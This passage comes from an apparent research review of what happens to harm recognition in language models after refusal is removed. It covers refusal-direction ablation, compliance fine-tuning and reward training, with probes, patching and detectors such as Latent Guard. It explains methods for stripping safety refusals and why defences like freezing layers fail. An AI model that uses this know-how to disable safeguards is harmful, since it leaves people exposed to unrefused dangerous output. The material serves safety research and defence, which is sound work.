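| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 36 → 29 |

Removing the refusal direction stopped OLMo and Qwen from refusing at all, and it changed their moral judgments no more than removing random directions did. In another run on OLMo, with a different set of requests, refusal fell from 0.25 to 0 and judgment accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of about one scenario in 48.

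These results show that refusal can disappear while much related knowledge stays readable and the model can still use it to answer moral questions, but they don't rule out some loss.

One reason is that the probes' accuracy was already at its maximum and could stay there even if ablation removed half the signal. If moral and neutral texts were 12 standard deviations apart, a probe with its threshold halfway between them would make almost no mistakes. If ablation halved the gap to 6, the probe would still be 99.87% accurate and would have an 87% chance of a perfect score on 100 test texts.

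The same kind of probe had also stayed at 100% when fine-tuning rotated OLMo's moral directions. A measure that doesn't reach its ceiling, such as the gap in standard deviations, would have been more informative.

The moral content was also likely to survive because, in OLMo, only 0.10 of the refusal direction's length lay within the moral subspace. By the formula above, removing the refusal direction would leave any direction in that subspace with at least √(1 − 0.10²), or 99.5%, of its length. A large loss of moral content would have required some indirect effect in later layers.

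Moral content is different from the harmfulness of a request. The texts used to find the moral subspace included fables, such as the one about a dog that loses its bone by grabbing at its own reflection, which has moral content but asks for nothing harmful. A request for instructions to make a toxin can also be dangerous without describing any wrongdoing. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 0.18 of the harm direction lay within the moral subspace, so ablation could have damaged most of the harm signal without affecting a moral-content probe. The table includes no probe for harmful requests.

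Llama is the exception in both columns where change was possible. Ablation only halved its refusals, and it got seven more moral scenarios wrong. Its accuracy on those scenarios was 0.604 after removal of the refusal direction, compared with about 0.75 for random directions of the same size. Its moral judgment also began to worsen before its refusal rate fell. At half strength, ablation already led it to get four more scenarios wrong, while the refusal rate was still 0.90.

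Reblitz-Richardson attributes the drop to Llama's broader use of moral content when deciding whether to refuse. A refusal direction computed from such a model would contain some of that content, so removing the direction would remove that content too. This explanation fits the interchange results for Llama and OLMo, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

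In the Llama result, the new probes remained 100% accurate while the model's own judgments got worse. The information was still in the activations, but the model used it less well, which even a perfect probe score can't show.

After ablation, Llama seems to have kept some ability to tell clearly harmful requests from borderline ones. It still refused nearly half of the clearly harmful requests, but complied with 95% of the borderline ones, up from 70% before ablation. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of requests came from different tests that used different instructions to the model.

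### Cutting the link between harm and refusal

A more direct experiment disables refusal and then strengthens the harm signal. If refusal and harm were a single signal, strengthening the harm signal enough should restore refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested this, but disabled a set of attention heads that carry refusal instead of removing a direction.

Before the heads were disabled, adding a harm-recognition direction to Qwen2.5 and Mistral usually made the models interpret an input as harmful, and they refused in more than 93% of those cases. With the heads disabled, adding even very large amounts of the same direction did not increase refusal, although the models still treated the content as harmful.

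This test is good evidence that an intervention can stop a model's harm signal from triggering refusal while later layers still respond to that signal in other ways. Like any steering test, it doesn't measure how strong a harm signal an altered model produces on its own.

### Effects beyond refusal

If ablation removed only refusal, an ablated model would behave exactly like the original on tasks that gave it nothing to refuse. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this with such a task. Four models read the same briefing material about a company and bet on whether its shares would rise or fall. Each model made this decision five times per stock per week, for 60 Polish stocks over 18 weeks, giving 21,600 decisions in total. The two original models never refused.

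The ablated models still made different decisions:

| Change after ablation | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Stated confidence (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |

Each ablated model was more optimistic than its original and used fewer words of doubt, but the two models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. The rising market doesn't explain the optimism, since each ablated model saw the same evidence as its original and was more optimistic in falling weeks too. A general loss of ability isn't a convincing explanation either, because all the replies were in the required format and Qwen did equally well before and after ablation on every instruction-following check.

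Only Fafuła's test of optimism was both planned in advance and clear in its result. Fafuła finalized the word list for measuring doubt after the data came in, so that finding is exploratory. Both ablated models came from the same producer, whose procedure isn't fully public, and the study covered one task in one language. It also lacked a comparison with models altered along a random direction, so the side effects, though real for these models, might come from altering the weights at all rather than from the loss of refusal in particular.

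In the same study, the ablated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions it received. Fafuła discovered this by checking the exact tokens sent to each model, then discarded the run and repeated it with the correct template. Researchers who use probes to compare public ablated models with their originals could likewise mistake the effect of a formatting difference for an effect of ablation.

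Ablation can also change what a model reports about its own internal state. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The unmodified Gemma3-27B chat model detected 10.8% of the injections and never reported one that wasn't there. With its refusal direction removed, it detected 63.8%, but it also reported one in 7.3% of trials without an injection. Four other models showed similar changes.

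The researchers suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses correct reports as well as false ones. The base model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were, so ablation hadn't simply returned the model to its state before chat training. The result suggests that the ordinary model had information it could use but didn't report. It also means that ablation can change a model's answers to questions about itself without changing what it represents, which makes it harder to measure harm recognition by asking the model.

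These side effects mean that an ablated model differs from the original in more than its refusals, which matters when researchers use an ablated model as a starting point for new safety training. None of the side effects shows that harm recognition was damaged.

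## What remains after fine-tuning a model to comply?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. If those examples show compliance with harmful requests, a chat model may almost completely stop refusing. Fine-tuning can damage harm recognition in more ways than ablation can, because it can change any weights the developer leaves trainable instead of removing a single direction. Researchers probing such models still find that harmful and harmless requests produce different activations in at least some layers. But the signal often moves, and in some models it is harder to read in the later layers.

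### Two versions of Llama 2

In an early comparison from 2024, Leong and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests with compliant answers and another to take on a new identity. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of both versions' replies at about 4.5 on a five-point scale, compared with nearly 1 for the original model.

The researchers first traced the harm signal through the original model. They copied activations from a harmful request into a nearly identical harmless one, such as a question about making a pie instead of a bomb, and measured how much this shifted the model's response from "Sure" toward "Sorry". Information about the harmful words reached the chat template's tokens at about layer 10 and the last token of the prompt at about layer 14. Later layers turned it into a refusal signal.

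For each layer, they then took the difference between the original model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last prompt token. They used this difference as a frozen probe on both fine-tuned versions:

| Model | Probe at layers 14 to 19 | Probe above layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Works well | Works well |
| Identity version | Works well | Works well |
| Harmful-example version | Works well | Drops sharply |

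Harmful-example training also moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones. Identity training moved both by about the same distance, and Leong and colleagues concluded that it shifts activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't establish this, because moving every request by the same amount along the harmfulness direction would also produce them, without changing AUROC.

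Both versions became far less likely to open with a refusal. In the harmful-example version, the logit of "Sorry" fell by 10.3 on average and the logit of "Here" rose by 3.7, which multiplies the odds of "Here" over "Sorry" by about 1.2 million (e^14). In the identity version, "Sorry" fell by 5.1 and "Here" rose by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 15,000.

The last layer's MLP contributed most to these shifts in both versions. It mainly promoted words that open a compliant reply and suppressed refusal words much less, so refusal signals from earlier layers may still have been present but outweighed. In the harmful-example version, MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 also promoted refusal words less, and the frozen probe began to fail in the same layers.

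The surviving harm signal did not make the identity version safer. Leong and colleagues started the models' replies with refusal text written by the original model. Even with 50 tokens of this text, both versions still produced unsafe replies about half as often as they did without it. The identity version generally produced them more often, although the harm probe worked as well on it as on the original.

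### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on the models' internal representation of harmfulness.

Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that the internal signal for refusal also barely changed. If so, fine-tuning must disrupt refusal after that signal forms, perhaps where the last layers determine the opening words of the response. The identity version of Llama 2 would fit this account, but the harmful-example version fits it less well, because its activations at the end of the prompt changed so much that a frozen probe no longer worked on them.

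Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on one kind of harm can weaken safety in other areas because refusal directions are similar across categories of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more. Training that acts mainly on refusal in one category would then affect refusal in others. Tian and colleagues found that fine-tuning a coding model on harmful examples unrelated to code also weakened its refusals of requests for malicious code. This result fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation, but the experiment didn't test whether the refusal signal was responsible.

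Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built, uses the harm signal directly. It classifies a request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for refused harmful requests or accepted harmless ones. If it flags the request, the software running the model can cut off the reply, whether or not the model would have refused.

The researchers tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken the models. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. These prompts were all harmful, so the percentages are detection rates and depend on each detector's threshold. The researchers also report good results on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

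Detecting harmful requests in a fine-tuned model is a different task from detecting jailbreaks in an ordinary chat model. An operator who keeps the original model's centres for the harmful and harmless groups is using a frozen probe. If fine-tuning shifts all the activations, harmful requests may end up closer to the harmless centre. Recomputing the centres avoids this but requires new activations from labelled requests.

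### Refitted probes on compliant models

Tian and colleagues tested whether a new probe could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on harmful examples, and trained separate probes on each model before and after. The probes read the last prompt token of 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests, and the researchers scored each probe only on requests left out of its training.

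The AUROC curves before and after fine-tuning nearly overlapped across the layers. In the late layers, AUROC stayed above 0.97 in all three models, yet the models complied with 98.48%, 96.97% and 97.47% of harmful coding requests from HarmBench. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model comply with almost all such requests without removing the linearly readable information about harm.

Tian and colleagues caution that the original safety mechanism may still have changed, because they trained a separate probe for each model. Differences in vocabulary between the two sets of requests could also account for part of the score. Both sets came from the same cybersecurity collection, which should make their wording more alike, but comparing the score with that of a word-count classifier on the same requests would help show how much vocabulary contributes.

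### Did the signal in Llama 2 rotate?

The drop above layer 19 in Llama 2 could come from a rotation, which a frozen probe can miss. Refitted probes recovered plenty of information from the late layers of other fine-tuned models. Tian and colleagues measured an average rotation of 54 degrees after harmful fine-tuning.

A rotation of that size would not always sharply lower the frozen probe's AUROC. If the two groups start 4 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier example, the AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.95. If they start 2 standard deviations apart, it falls from 0.92 to 0.80. A well-separated signal would have to rotate much further, say by 80 degrees, for the AUROC to fall below 0.7.

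Another possible explanation is that the model lost its refusal signal. The Llama 2 probe used activations at the last prompt token, which tend to group by whether the model will refuse. In the upper layers of the original model, the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests probably included a large refusal component. Fine-tuning that suppressed this component would worsen the probe's performance even if the harm signal were unchanged. The change in the MLPs of layers 18 to 23 fits this explanation particularly well. The harm signal itself could also have weakened.

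Later results don't settle the question, because the studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Probe | Requests | Result in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Frozen, difference of averages | Many kinds of harm, against general instructions | Sharp drop above layer 19 in one of two versions |
| Tian and colleagues | Three newer models, two from the Llama family | Refitted, logistic regression | Cybersecurity | AUROC above 0.97 |
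| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, among others | Frozen, logistic regression | Harmful and harmless requests from one dataset | AUROC of at least 0.892 at all tested layers, including layer 24 |

In the last row, a frozen probe still works above layer 19, which shows that harmful fine-tuning doesn't necessarily rotate the signal too far for the probe to detect. But this result comes from a newer model, and the three studies used different training examples. Llama 2 may represent harm in a way that is easier to disrupt, or the examples used to fine-tune it may have changed its upper layers more.

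Training a new probe on the version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on harmful examples would narrow the possibilities. If the new probe detected harm accurately in the layers above 19, then either the information had moved or the old probe had depended on refusal. If it failed as the old one did, the linear signal had weakened. A second probe at the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found activations grouped by harmfulness, would help distinguish a rotated harm signal from a missing refusal signal.

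### The order of the scores survives better than the threshold

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* contains the most extensive measurements of frozen probes. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Before fine-tuning, the models refused at least 91% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the largest amount of harmful data in the study, they refused at most 6%.

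The researchers fitted probes at four depths in each of six original models, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and applied them unchanged to three fine-tuned copies of each model. Across the 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 0.500 to 0.950 and was 0.60 or lower in 49 cases. A probe that gave every request the same label would have an accuracy of 0.500.

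In most cases, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones much better than chance, but it could barely classify them as harmful or harmless. The further fine-tuning had moved the scores, the lower the probe's accuracy tended to be (rank correlation −0.80). The signal in these models resembles the shifted signal in the earlier toy example more than the intact one.

Lee and colleagues took both kinds of request from one dataset to limit differences in style. A classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.992 on AdvBench and Alpaca, a common pairing of harmful requests with ordinary instructions, but 0.834 to 0.846 on the matched requests. The frozen probes beat this classifier on the matched requests in 67 of the 72 cases. Most of the probes therefore used information that word counts don't capture, though the margin was sometimes small.

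The base models mentioned earlier, which received exactly the same tokens as their chat versions, already had much of that extra information:

| What separates the requests | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 0.834–0.846 |
| New probes on base models | 0.907–0.944 |
| New probes on their chat versions | 0.946–0.976 |
| Frozen probes on the six fine-tuned models | 0.750–0.995 |

At each depth, the chat model's AUROC was only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than its base model's. So a fine-tuned model could lose all the separation that safety training added and still reach an AUROC of 0.92.

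Memorisation may have inflated the frozen probes' scores. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used separate requests for fitting and testing and excluded anything that could have been in the fine-tuning data. The probe's AUROC then ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier based on word counts, so its advantage ranged from slight to clear.

### What a new threshold recovers

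If fine-tuning mainly shifts the scores, a detector may need only a new threshold. Lee and colleagues kept the probe's weights unchanged and set the threshold so that 5% of a sample of harmless requests scored above it. This method needs no harmful examples, so it is practical for a company that checks its customers' fine-tuned models.

They tested the new threshold on 200 harmful requests and 100 other harmless ones. Calling every request harmless would give an accuracy of 0.33 on this set, and some of the Tulu and OLMo probes scored 0.33 or 0.34 at the old threshold. They had stopped flagging almost anything. Accuracy at the new threshold was usually much better, especially in the earlier layers:

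| Depth in the model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30% | 0.81–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.94 |
| About 45% | 0.79–0.87 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 |
| About 60% | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.45–0.73 |
| About 75% | 0.72–0.74 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.76–0.83 |

If the detector flags 5% of the harmless requests, as intended, an accuracy of 0.97 means it catches about 98% of the harmful ones, 0.65 means it catches half, and 0.45 means it catches a fifth. The same kind of probe can therefore detect harm well at one depth of a fine-tuned model and poorly at another.

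In the later layers of Llama and OLMo, the frozen probe fits the altered model less well even after allowing for the shift. Rotation, weakening or the loss of a refusal component could cause this. The pattern partly matches the Llama 2 result, where the frozen probe worked in the middle layers and failed near the top. Leong and colleagues had proposed using probes at layers 14 to 16 as detectors for that reason.

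The stricter test on Llama gives a more modest estimate. On new requests, moving the threshold raised average balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests, from 0.602 to 0.713. The detector flagged 4% to 9% of harmless requests, which at that balanced accuracy means it caught roughly half of the harmful ones. It could be useful as one safeguard among several, but it would miss too many harmful requests to replace refusal.

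Resetting the threshold can also make a detector worse. It lowered accuracy in 4 of 12 Llama cases in the larger comparison. On a model fine-tuned with harmless data, it reduced balanced accuracy by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. An operator should compare the old and new thresholds on labelled requests before switching.

Even a perfectly accurate detector would not restore the model's own refusals. It reads the activations but acts outside the model, so the model's later layers still produce compliance.

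### Why the original model's states restore refusal

Lee and colleagues used the patching test described earlier to find where the fine-tuned models lose the ability to refuse. The patched model in effect uses the original model's layers up to the patch and the fine-tuned model's layers after it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the original model's state into the fine-tuned model after layer 12 restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful requests. Patching after layer 15 restored it for 77% to 91%, and after layer 18 for 90% to 93%, close to the original model's rate. Since the fine-tuned upper layers could still produce a refusal when given the original model's state, the fine-tuned model's own state at that depth must have lacked something needed for refusal or contained something that blocked it.

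The hybrid that switched to the altered layers after layer 12 still complied, although the original model had computed its entire state up to that point. Probes on nearby layers of the original model separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.97. An undamaged harm signal at layer 12 was therefore not enough to produce refusal in this model.

The simplest account is that the original model's middle layers use information about harm to prepare a refusal, and fine-tuning disrupts this step. A patch below these layers supplies the input, which the altered layers don't process properly, while a patch above them supplies the finished result. This explains how information about harm can stay readable throughout the model while refusal disappears.

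Controls on Llama tested what the copied state contributes. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused when the state came from the same request, a different harmful request or a harmless one:

| Original model's state taken from | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same request | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful request | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
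| A harmless request | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

At layers 18 and 23, the state from a different harmful request was about half as effective as the state from the matching request. This suggests that the state at these layers contains details of the particular request as well as a general signal of harm or refusal. By layer 27, the state from any harmful request worked almost equally well, probably because it already contained the decision to refuse.

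With the largest amount of harmful data, refusal returned about halfway through the Llama, Tulu and OLMo models, 65% of the way through Qwen and 81% of the way through Yi. In every model, this was deeper than with the smallest amount that had removed refusals. No single layer therefore marks where models connect harm to refusal.

### Whether one direction is missing

Patching doesn't show which part of the copied vector matters. Lee and colleagues tried adding only the original model's refusal direction back to the fine-tuned models. In Llama, the best result was a refusal rate of 37%, compared with 92% in the original. In Qwen, one setting raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%. But the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, so adding the direction made refusal common without restoring its link to harm.

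The researchers also computed the difference between the original and fine-tuned states over many requests and found the one direction that captured most of it. They then copied only that direction, or everything except that direction:

| Model and layer | Refusals, whole difference copied | Main direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 93% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (another fine-tuned copy), layer 26 | 95% | 3% | 68% |
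| Yi-1.5-9B, layer 40 | 85% | 17% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-13B, layer 22 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The largest change that fine-tuning makes to the activations isn't necessarily the one that stops refusal. In OLMo, a single direction was enough for refusal. In the first Llama example, neither the main direction nor the rest worked well alone, so refusal depended on a combination of the two. In the other Llama copy, most of the useful information lay outside the main direction.

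The same study found that the weight changes from fine-tuning aligned with the original refusal direction only 2.1 to 2.5 times as much as with a random vector. This is a small overlap, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions overlaps very little with any given direction. Fine-tuning, unlike ablation, can therefore stop a model from refusing without acting mainly on its refusal direction.

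### Undoing part of the weight change

Refusal can also return when a developer removes part of the fine-tuning update, the difference between the new and old weights. Lee and colleagues split each weight matrix's update into components ordered by size and removed the two largest. In their basic experiment, this restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random components never raised the rate above 26%, although those components were also smaller.

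The repaired models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Across 12 fine-tuned copies of three models, average refusal of AdvBench's harmful requests fell from 95.5% in the originals to 1% after fine-tuning, then rose to 94% after the repair. The repaired models refused 0.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, which only sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the originals.

The remaining part of the update had evidently not erased harm recognition. But recognition may not have been intact before the repair, since the two removed components could have damaged the harm signal as well as the path to refusal. In Llama, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it.

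### Freezing the layers did not protect refusal

Preventing changes to the layers that patching identified as important was not an effective defence. When Lee and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with every layer up to the recovery depth frozen (18 of 32 layers in Llama), refusal still collapsed in all six models.

In a repeat of the patching test on the new Llama models, the recovery depth had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, and the original model's state at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusal. In the other five models, the recovery depth was roughly two to nine layers above the frozen part. With the earlier layers frozen, training had disrupted refusal in later ones. Patching had correctly identified where one set of fine-tuned models failed, but fine-tuning could also cause failures at other layers.

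The frozen models are also the clearest case of bypass among these experiments. Freezing their lower layers kept the activations there identical to the original model's. In Llama, this left the harm signal unchanged through layer 17, yet the model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusal without changing the harm signal in more than half of the model's layers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so it may still damage the signal.

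The refusal rates hide another effect of freezing. Llama Guard 3 rated fewer replies as unsafe when the lower layers were frozen:

| Model | Refusals, lower layers frozen | Unsafe replies, nothing frozen | Unsafe replies, lower layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
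| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of each model had almost no such benefit. Across all six models, the share of replies that were safe without a standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these replies were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, one model repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical.

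Replies like this suggest that the harm signal still influenced what some of the models wrote, even though it no longer made them open with a refusal. Such replies were least common in Llama, at 9%, and most common in OLMo-2-13B, at more than half.

Freezing the lower layers protected refusal when only a small part of the training data was harmful. With 5% harmful data, Llama kept a refusal rate of 74% to 92% with those layers frozen, compared with 0% to 10% without, and it still learned the intended task. With 15% harmful data, the refusal rate with frozen layers fell to between 8% and 14%. The method may help a company whose customer accidentally includes some harmful examples, but it fails against someone who can choose how much harmful data to use.

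## Does a model that no longer refuses still judge requests harmful?

Some models that have stopped refusing still label harmful requests as harmful when prompted to judge them. Others give them lower harm ratings or barely distinguish them from harmless ones. A stated judgement is an output, so training that changes whether a model refuses can also change how it labels or rates a request. A lower rating may therefore mean that the model recognises harm less well, or only that its outputs about harm have changed.

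### Readable information and stated judgement

A probe extracts information from activations before the model generates any text. For the model to state a judgement, later layers must also use that information to give the right word a high logit.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a failure in these last steps. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for argument structures left out of the probe's training.

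When a model can answer only "yes" or "no", its answer depends on a single number, the difference between the two logits:

m = (u_yes − u_no) · h

Here h is the final hidden state and each u is a word's row in the output matrix. The model answers "yes" if m is above 0. In Qwen, m was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.89), but it was above 0 for every conclusion. Changing only the cutoff raised accuracy to 81%.

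The same comparison could show why a model calls every request harmless. If m still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones, the model's cutoff is in the wrong place. If only a probe can rank them, the information exists but doesn't reach the answer. If neither can, there is no readable judgement. The method doesn't always find hidden knowledge. On a navigation task too long for the model to follow, the probe's AUROC was only 0.58.

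Other tasks show similar gaps. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), models had to give each query three labels describing the capabilities it requires. Probes got all three right for 94% of queries, compared with 68% for the models' own answers. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained for the task and the models saw only four examples.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found that models represent whether a mathematical problem is solvable along one direction and what they will say about its solvability along another. If models represent harm the same way, training could change what a model says about a request without changing whether it recognizes the request as harmful.

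A model can also correctly say that a practice is harmful and then help with it anyway. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did this. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance.

### Lower harm ratings in Gemma

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, asked for harm ratings before and after training that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. They gave Gemma3-12B, a chat model from Google, 100 requests from a safety benchmark and asked it to rate each from 0 (completely harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability:

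E = Σ i · p(i), for i from 0 to 9

The mean rating was 7.97 for the original model and 5.96 for the altered one. The altered model rated 93% of the requests lower and 3% higher.

Ratings dropped across categories of harm, and Russinovich and colleagues take this as a sign that training changed a shared notion of harmfulness instead of separate rules for refusing each category. One point in favour of their reading is that the rating task, like the reply-inversion test, lets a model recognise harm without saying "sorry" or "no", so suppressing those words doesn't explain the drop.

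But for every rating, the model also uses the same final steps to turn its internal result into a digit. A change in those steps would lower ratings across all categories too. For example, a model trained to help with harmful requests might also learn to describe them as less serious.

The drop in the mean rating could also come from the formula, which, as written, doesn't rescale the digits' probabilities to add up to 1. If the researchers applied it that way, and the altered model put a quarter of its probability on tokens other than digits, the mean would fall from 7.97 to about 5.98 even if the model rated every request as before.

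A mean harmfulness rating of 5.96 is also well above the middle of the scale. But the study doesn't report how the altered model rates harmless requests, so we can't tell whether it still distinguishes them from harmful ones. It would separate the two groups clearly if harmless requests averaged 1, but hardly at all if they averaged 5.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly found that when the kind of input changed, a given harm score computed from activations no longer meant the same thing, but the scores still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. The fall in Gemma's mean rating could be a similar change.

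The study also has no comparison model trained on harmless data, and such training can change harm scores too. *DataShield* (2026) measured an internal harm score before and after fine-tuning on harmless examples. The score for harmful prompts changed markedly from the middle layers onward, but harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separable. *DataShield* attributes the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply.

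### An experiment that would separate recognition from reporting

Activation patching could show where the change in Gemma's ratings arises. Researchers would give the original and altered models the same request, followed by the rating question. They would then copy the original model's activations at the request's tokens into the altered model and let its remaining layers produce a rating.

If copying the original model's activations into the altered model raises its rating from about 6 to about 8, the altered model can still convert the original representation into the original rating, so the representation of the request must have changed. If the rating stays near 6, the change is in the layers that convert the representation into a rating. Copying the altered model's activations into the original would check this, because a weakened representation should lower the original model's rating.

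Russinovich and colleagues put the rating instruction before the request, so the activations at the request's tokens could already reflect the task of rating it. If the instruction came after the request, those activations would be the same as in an ordinary conversation, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. Researchers should also leave the final position unpatched, since its activations may already contain the rating.

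Two simpler measurements would help to interpret the result:

| Measurement | If only reporting changed | If recognition weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations copied in at the request | Rating stays near 6 | Rating rises toward 8 |
| Refitted probe on the request, with no rating question | About as accurate as before | Less accurate |
| Ratings of harmful, borderline and harmless requests | Lower, but mostly in the same order | More harmless requests rated above harmful ones |

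The borderline requests are needed because a harmless request already rated 0 can't go lower. Lowering every other rating by 2 points would narrow the gap between harmful and harmless requests even if the model recognized harm as well as before, so the order of the ratings is a better guide to recognition than the gap.

In practice, a representation may weaken slightly while the reporting also changes, in which case patching would restore only part of the original rating.

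### The rotated refusal subspace

Russinovich and colleagues examined the activations of a different model, Gemma2-9B, before and after the same kind of training. In each version, they found the four main directions in which layer 22 activations for 62 harmful requests differed from those for 100 harmless ones. They call the space spanned by these directions the refusal subspace.

Two four-dimensional subspaces have four principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to those already chosen. The four angles averaged 29.2 degrees.

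The change is clear, but the two subspaces still overlap a lot. If all four angles were 29.2 degrees, any direction in one subspace would keep 87% of its length when projected onto the other. Two random four-dimensional subspaces in a space with thousands of dimensions would be nearly at right angles.

A model may still recognize harm after a rotation of this size. Tsatsos found that old probes still worked after similar rotations and that directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much, so Gemma's 29.2 degrees may largely reflect the amount of training rather than its content. Estimating four directions from 62 harmful requests would also produce some angle by chance. Computing the subspace twice, from separate halves of the prompts, would show how large that angle is.

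The researchers then changed the original model's activations and counted refusals of 42 harmful requests:

| Change to the original model's activations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove the original subspace | 28.6% |
| Remove the altered model's subspace | 61.9% |
| Replace the original subspace with the altered model's | 47.6% |

Removing the altered model's subspace had about half the effect of removing the original one, so the two subspaces overlap in function as well as geometry. Replacing one with the other restored refusal for only 8 more of the 42 requests than removal alone did.

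These tests show a change in directions that affect refusal, but they don't isolate harm, because the contrast used to find the directions mixes the harm and refusal signals. The ratings also came from a different model, Gemma3-12B, so the rotation in Gemma2-9B can't explain why they fell.

### Equal compliance, different judgements

Training that rewards compliance doesn't always lower a model's stated judgements of harm. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusal from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: reward-based training, supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, and ablation of a refusal direction. All the altered models scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance.

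The researchers then asked each model about harmful requests instead of asking it to carry them out. The questions covered how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. They calculated the scores from the probabilities of the answer labels, so untidy formatting didn't lower a model's score.

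After reward-based training, both models judged the harmfulness of requests about as their originals did. After supervised fine-tuning, these judgements collapsed in both models. Ablation weakened them in Qwen but barely changed them in Llama. Reblitz-Richardson found the reverse pattern for moral judgement after ablation.

The result for reward-based training conflicts with Gemma's lower harm ratings, but the models, training and questions all differed, so the cause is unclear. A model may have learned that a request breaks the rules and also come to rate it as less harmful. The reward-based result still shows that a model can learn to comply for reward without calling harmful requests less serious.

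The collapse after supervised fine-tuning may reflect broader damage. Llama's score fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on arithmetic word problems and from 68.3% to 0% on a coding test. A model in that state might answer any question badly, including one about harm. Qwen's arithmetic score fell much less, from 83.8% to 74.6%, but its score for following instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the training settings weren't fully matched, which may account for some of the difference between the methods.

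They also tested whether the models could act on their judgements. Before answering, each model received an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe. The table shows harmfulness scores from 1 to 5, without and with this instruction:

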